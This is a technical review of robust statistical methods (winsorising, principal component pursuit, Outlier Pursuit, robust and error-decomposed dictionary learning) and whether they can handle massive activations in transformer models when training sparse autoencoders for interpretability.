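Winsorising keeps every point but clips its extreme values. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to transformer activations to check whether a few dimensions distort two measures of how widely the activations spread. The paper clips values in the five dimensions with the highest variance at three standard deviations from the mean. In its data, the top dimension accounted for only about 9% of the variance on average, and at most 17%.

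The same rule would not be enough for massive activations, because the outliers inflate the standard deviation. If $u$ is a single dimension, its standard deviation is about 5. Clipping then moves the outliers from 50 to about 15, and the dimension still has 70% of the total variance. A cut-off based on the median absolute deviation would avoid this, because a 1% share of outliers barely affects it.

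### Splitting the data into low-rank and sparse parts

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, treat the extreme values as a second component of the data. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row for each of $N$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ dimensions. Principal component pursuit looks for a low-rank matrix $L$ and a sparse matrix $S$ that add up to $X$:

$$\min_{L,S}\ \lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda\lVert S\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=X .$$

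The nuclear norm $\lVert L\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, and $\lVert S\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of $S$. Candès and colleagues set $\lambda=1/\sqrt{\max(N,d)}$, which leaves no parameter to tune. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can find a global minimum.

Candès and colleagues do not discuss massive activations, but we can calculate whether their method would put them in $L$ or $S$. Suppose $n$ tokens have the same value $a$ in each of $k$ dimensions and zero elsewhere. This block has a single nonzero singular value, $a\sqrt{kn}$, which is its penalty in $L$. Its penalty in $S$ is $akn/\sqrt N$ when there are more tokens than dimensions. The penalty is therefore smaller in $S$ when $kn<N$ and smaller in $L$ when $kn>N$.

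For 100,000 tokens with 768 dimensions, and 50 units on each affected token, the costs are:

| Pattern | Cost in $L$ | Cost in $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions, 1,000 tokens | 1,581 | 274 |
| Three dimensions, all tokens | 15,811 | 27,386 |
| One dimension, all tokens | 15,811 | 15,811 |
| All 768 dimensions, 1,000 tokens | 1,581 | 4,382 |

The method therefore puts a massive activation in three dimensions into $S$ and a constant offset in three dimensions into $L$. For an offset in a single dimension, the two placements tie. The last row has the same norms as the first but the opposite result, because the method depends on the coordinate axes. It would separate massive activations only because models happen to concentrate them in a few dimensions.

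Real models can have both patterns at once. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that GPT2-Medium has extreme values in the same dimensions at every position, with the largest at the first token. Suppose 99% of tokens have 5 units in each of the three dimensions and the other 1% have 50. The objective is 2,230 with everything in $L$ and 2,985 with everything in $S$, but only 1,828 with the shared 5 units in $L$ and the extra 45 in $S$. Principal component pursuit could therefore separate an offset from the massive activations on top of it, which neither centring nor a norm filter does alone.

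These costs treat each pattern in isolation. To guarantee that the method recovers the true $L$ and $S$ from complete data, Candès and colleagues need further conditions. Let $U$ and $V$ contain the singular vectors of the true $L$, for tokens and dimensions respectively, and let $r$ be its rank. The incoherence conditions are

$$\max_i\lVert U^\top e_i\rVert^2\le\frac{\mu r}{N},\qquad \max_j\lVert V^\top e_j\rVert^2\le\frac{\mu r}{d},\qquad \max_{i,j}\big|(UV^\top)_{ij}\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\mu r}{Nd}},$$

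where $e_i$ picks out one token and $e_j$ one dimension. A small $\mu$ means that the low-rank part is spread over many tokens and dimensions, so that it isn't sparse itself. The nonzero entries of $S$ must also lie in random places, since a sparse part that is confined to a few columns has low rank itself.

Activations with outliers violate both requirements. The massive activations all lie in the same three columns of $S$. The theorem also limits $\mu r$ to a constant times $d/(\log N)^2$, which is about 6 here. Because the offset uses only three of the 768 dimensions, $\mu r$ is at least 256, so the constant would have to be above 44. Even without the offset and with the best possible $\mu$ of 1, the rank could be at most about six times the constant. GPT-2's ordinary tokens need at least 25 directions, since no single direction has more than about 4% of their variance, and a layer in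 superposition may use all 768.

The assumption that corrupted entries occur in random places also fails in other applications. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformed ℓ1 Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis*, give the example of surveillance video, in which people and vehicles form connected regions. They drop this assumption and replace both norms with non-convex penalties. They still assume that the remaining part has low rank, which is the bigger obstacle for activations.

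### Removing whole tokens

Outlier Pursuit, by Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, assumes that some data points are entirely corrupted. It replaces $S$ with a matrix $C$ that is nonzero on only a few tokens:

$$\min_{L,C}\ \lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda\sum_i\lVert c_i\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+C=X,$$

where $c_i$ is the part of $C$ for token $i$. Rotating the activations doesn't change the result, so it no longer matters how many dimensions an outlier uses.

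Xu and colleagues prove that the method finds the ordinary tokens' subspace exactly if the fraction $\gamma$ of outliers satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{9}{121\,\mu r}.$$

Here $r$ is the dimension of the subspace, and $\mu$ measures how evenly the ordinary tokens cover it, with 1 as the best case. If 1% of tokens are outliers, the condition allows $r$ to be at most 7, even with $\mu=1$. They also show that no method can always succeed once $\gamma\ge1/(r+1)$, which for 1% outliers means $r\ge99$. To see why, suppose the ordinary tokens divide equally among $r$ directions and the outliers lie along one more direction, as massive activations do, in a group of the same size. Nothing in the data then identifies which group is the outliers.

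The example reaches the same limit. With the recommended $\lambda=3/(7\sqrt{\gamma N})$ and 100,000 tokens, the outliers add 678 to the objective if they are placed in $C$ and 1,581 if they are placed in $L$, so the method removes them. The 99,000 ordinary tokens would add 1,342 in $C$. If their variance is spread evenly over 25 directions, they would add 1,573 in $L$, so the objective is lower when every token is treated as an outlier. Increasing $\lambda$ raises the penalty on $C$, which helps keep the ordinary tokens in $L$, but above $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$ the outliers go back into $L$ too. No value of $\lambda$ separates the two groups if the ordinary variance is spread evenly over 99 or more directions. A cut-off on the norm would separate them easily because these outliers have large norms, which the theory doesn't assume.

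### Robust losses for dictionaries

PCA looks for a few directions, so low rank is a natural assumption. Dictionary learning replaces it with sparse codes, and its robust versions mostly change the reconstruction loss. de Araujo, Hirata and Rakotomamonjy (2017), in *Concave losses for robust dictionary learning*, replace each squared error with $g(\lVert x_i-Dz_i\rVert)$, where $g$ grows more slowly than the square. Their algorithm repeatedly solves an ordinary dictionary problem in which token $i$ has the weight

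$$s_i=\frac{g'(\rho_i)}{2\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\lVert x_i-Dz_i\rVert .$$

When $g$ is the identity, a token with an error of 50 gets 1/50 of the weight of a token with an error of 1. When $g$ is the logarithm, it gets about 1/2,500. The Huber loss, which *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* (2014) uses for a related method, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

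For the example with 1% of outliers, the table gives the outliers' share of the total loss before the dictionary has learned anything:

| Loss for an error of length $\rho$ | Outliers' share |
|---|---|
| $\rho^2$ | 96% |
| $\rho$ | 34% |
| $\log(1+\rho)$ | 5% |
| $\min(\rho,2)$ | 2% |

The dictionary still learns the outlier direction $u$ when outliers make up a small share of the loss, because one feature along $u$ removes their error completely. With the logarithmic loss, that feature lowers the average loss by 0.039, compared with 0.010 for a feature along a direction with 4% of the ordinary variance. Once the dictionary has learned $u$, the outliers have small errors and return to full weight.

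de Araujo and colleagues recognise that a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can fit outliers as well as everything else. They therefore compute the starting weights with small batches of directions, expecting these to fit the majority and leave the outliers with large errors. Massive activations would probably defeat this, since the first round uses squared error, and 96% of the squared error lies along one direction.

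In a two-dimensional test, the data consisted of two clusters of 250 points and 50 distant outliers. With the logarithmic loss, 47 of the outliers were among the 50 points with the largest errors, compared with 27 for the identity and none for K-SVD. On photographs of faces, replacing K-SVD with the robust dictionary raised accuracy in classifying gender from 81.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy in classifying ethnicity only from 96.2% to 96.9%.

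*Online Robust Dictionary Learning* (Lu, Shi and Jia, 2013) measures reconstruction error as the sum of absolute errors over all dimensions, $\lVert x-Dz\rVert_1$. A token with extreme values in three dimensions then loses weight only in those three. The algorithm processes data in small batches and stores weighted sums instead of the old data, so its memory use stays nearly constant.

On synthetic data with heavy noise, the method of Lu and colleagues had a reconstruction error of 0.067, compared with 0.051 for a version that used all the data at once and 0.505 for a squared-error online method. They warn that their method fails if the first data are mostly outliers. They also scale each data point to unit variance beforehand, so their tests include corrupted entries but no points with extreme norms.

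Robust losses also do not remove the instability of TopK features. A single aligned feature and a set of tiles can both reconstruct an outlier without error, so each loss function in the table has the same value for both.

### A separate term for outliers

A dictionary model can also include the outlier explicitly, as $x=Dz+e$ plus a little noise, with a sparse $e$. Chen and Wu (2013), in *Robust Dictionary Learning by Error Source Decomposition*, minimise

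$$\sum_i\lVert x_i-Dz_i-e_i\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert e_i\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert z_i\rVert_1 .$$

This is the same as adding one fixed feature for each coordinate axis to the dictionary. Minimizing over $e$ also gives a Huber loss. If $s$ is the error in one dimension before subtracting $e$, the minimum cost is $s^2$ when $|s|\le\lambda_1/2$ and $\lambda_1|s|-\lambda_1^2/4$ otherwise. *Robust PCA as Bilinear Decomposition with Outlier-Sparsity Regularization* (Mateos and Giannakis, 2011) establishes a similar connection for PCA. Computing $e$ explicitly has the practical advantage that a researcher can examine it.

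Whether a massive activation ends up in $e$ depends on the penalty weights. An outlier of Euclidean norm 50, spread equally over three dimensions, adds a penalty of $86.6\,\lambda_1$ in $e$ or $50\,\lambda_2$ as one aligned feature. With equal weights, which Chen and Wu use in an image experiment, the feature has the smaller penalty, so the dictionary learns the outlier direction. To keep that direction out of the dictionary, $\lambda_1$ has to be less than about $0.58\,\lambda_2$. Outliers in random places would not cause this problem, because no single feature could represent them all.

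Chen and Wu trained dictionaries on photographs with red characters pasted over them. Traces of red appeared in 1.22% of the directions their method learned and in 2.75% of those a standard method learned. When they used their method to remove a black line from an image of a texture, it also removed rare patterns that belonged to the texture. The same could happen with language models, where many of the concepts researchers hope to find are rare.

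### Guarantees with outliers in the data

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, keep the standard objective, squared error plus an $\ell_1$ penalty, and ask how many outliers it tolerates. They assume that each ordinary data point is a weighted sum of $k$ directions, chosen at random from a true dictionary of $m$ directions, plus bounded noise. The coefficients must be uncorrelated and neither too small nor too large. The true directions must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that any direction's absolute cosines with any $k$ others add up to at most 1/4. With enough data, the objective then has a local minimum within a small distance $r$ of the true dictionary.

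The outliers can be anything, as long as their total squared norm is small. The proof compares the loss at the true dictionary with the loss at dictionaries a distance $r$ away. The coefficients can always be set to zero, so an outlier's loss lies between zero and half its squared norm for any dictionary. If the ordinary data's loss rises over that distance by more than the outliers can offset, the minimum stays within $r$ of the true dictionary. Gribonval and colleagues call this robustness a side effect, since the objective was not designed for it.

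The bound on the outliers' squared norm, relative to that of the ordinary data, is at most $r^2/(4m)$. For a dictionary of 3,072 directions and the largest $r$ that the theorem permits, about 0.15, this is about 0.000002. In the example with 1% outliers, the actual ratio is about 25, which exceeds the bound by a factor of more than ten million. Gribonval and colleagues also derive a bound that uses norms instead of squared norms. This bound can be independent of $r$, but it also becomes very strict for large dictionaries.

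Typical SAE settings fail the other conditions even without outliers. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's absolute cosines with 64 others add up to about 1.8, and another condition limits $k$ to about 21 for a dictionary of this size. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so dictionary learning may still work when they fail, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will work for language models.

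### Little use on transformer activations so far

No one seems to have published an SAE for transformer activations that uses a Huber, absolute-error or concave reconstruction loss, or an attempt to separate massive activations with principal component pursuit or Outlier Pursuit. The common variants of the SAE objective listed in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) change the activation function or the sparsity term, or train the SAE to preserve the model's output, but none uses a robust loss. In the closest experiment, Naihin and Stambler divided each token's loss by its norm, which hardly changed probing accuracy. They fixed each token's weight in advance, whereas a robust loss adjusts it according to the token's remaining reconstruction error.

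Archetypal SAEs are only partly related to robust archetypal analysis. They require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of data points, or close to one. This keeps the directions near the data but does not protect against outliers, which are also data points and lie at the far edge of the region these averages can reach.

Some ideas from robust statistics are already in use under other names. Simon and colleagues initialize the SAE's bias to the geometric median. Filtering tokens by norm is a form of trimming, and scaling them to unit norm is the first step of spherical PCA. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, although spherical PCA needs both a robust centre and unit-norm scaling.

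### Corruption or signal

Most robust methods treat outliers as errors that a good estimate should ignore, such as faulty sensor readings or sunglasses in a face photograph. Massive activations, however, are part of the model's computation. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B predict text far worse without them, so a decomposition that discards them describes a much weaker model.

The objection also applies to constant offsets. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines dimensions in the last layer that are extreme on most inputs. Removing a few of them significantly affects the predictions of several language models. These dimensions make frequent words more likely, a sensible default when the context helps little, and the remaining dimensions can cancel the effect when a rare word fits better. A robust centre would treat much of this mechanism as background.

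However, separating the outliers doesn't require discarding them. Candès and colleagues point out that the sparse part is sometimes the one of interest. In surveillance video, $L$ is the empty street and $S$ contains the people. For a language model, the equivalent is to write

$$\hat{x}=m+Dz+e,$$

with a robust centre $m$, and to pass the whole sum back to the model. PC1 bypass is a simple case, in which $e$ is limited to one direction.

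Researchers must then separately explain whatever $e$ keeps out of the dictionary. For massive activations, this is a smaller task than explaining a typical feature set, because $e$ is close to one fixed vector that is either present or absent. They have to explain which tokens trigger the vector and what later layers do with it, and work on attention sinks already partly answers both questions. The task is harder if $e$ also absorbs rare concepts, as in Chen and Wu's texture example.

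Trimming and Outlier Pursuit remove the whole token. This is acceptable in Xu and colleagues' setting, where a fully corrupted point has nothing left to recover. But a full stop with a massive activation may still carry information about the sentence before it, and methods that remove only a few entries or one direction leave that information for the dictionary.

A researcher could check whether a robust dictionary has set aside the right part, $e$, by measuring the prediction loss twice, once with $e$ added back and once with $e$ replaced by its average. The first loss measures what the dictionary misses, and the difference between the two measures how much the model relies on $e$. If the difference is large, the model uses something in $e$, and a list of dictionary features is an incomplete account of the layer.
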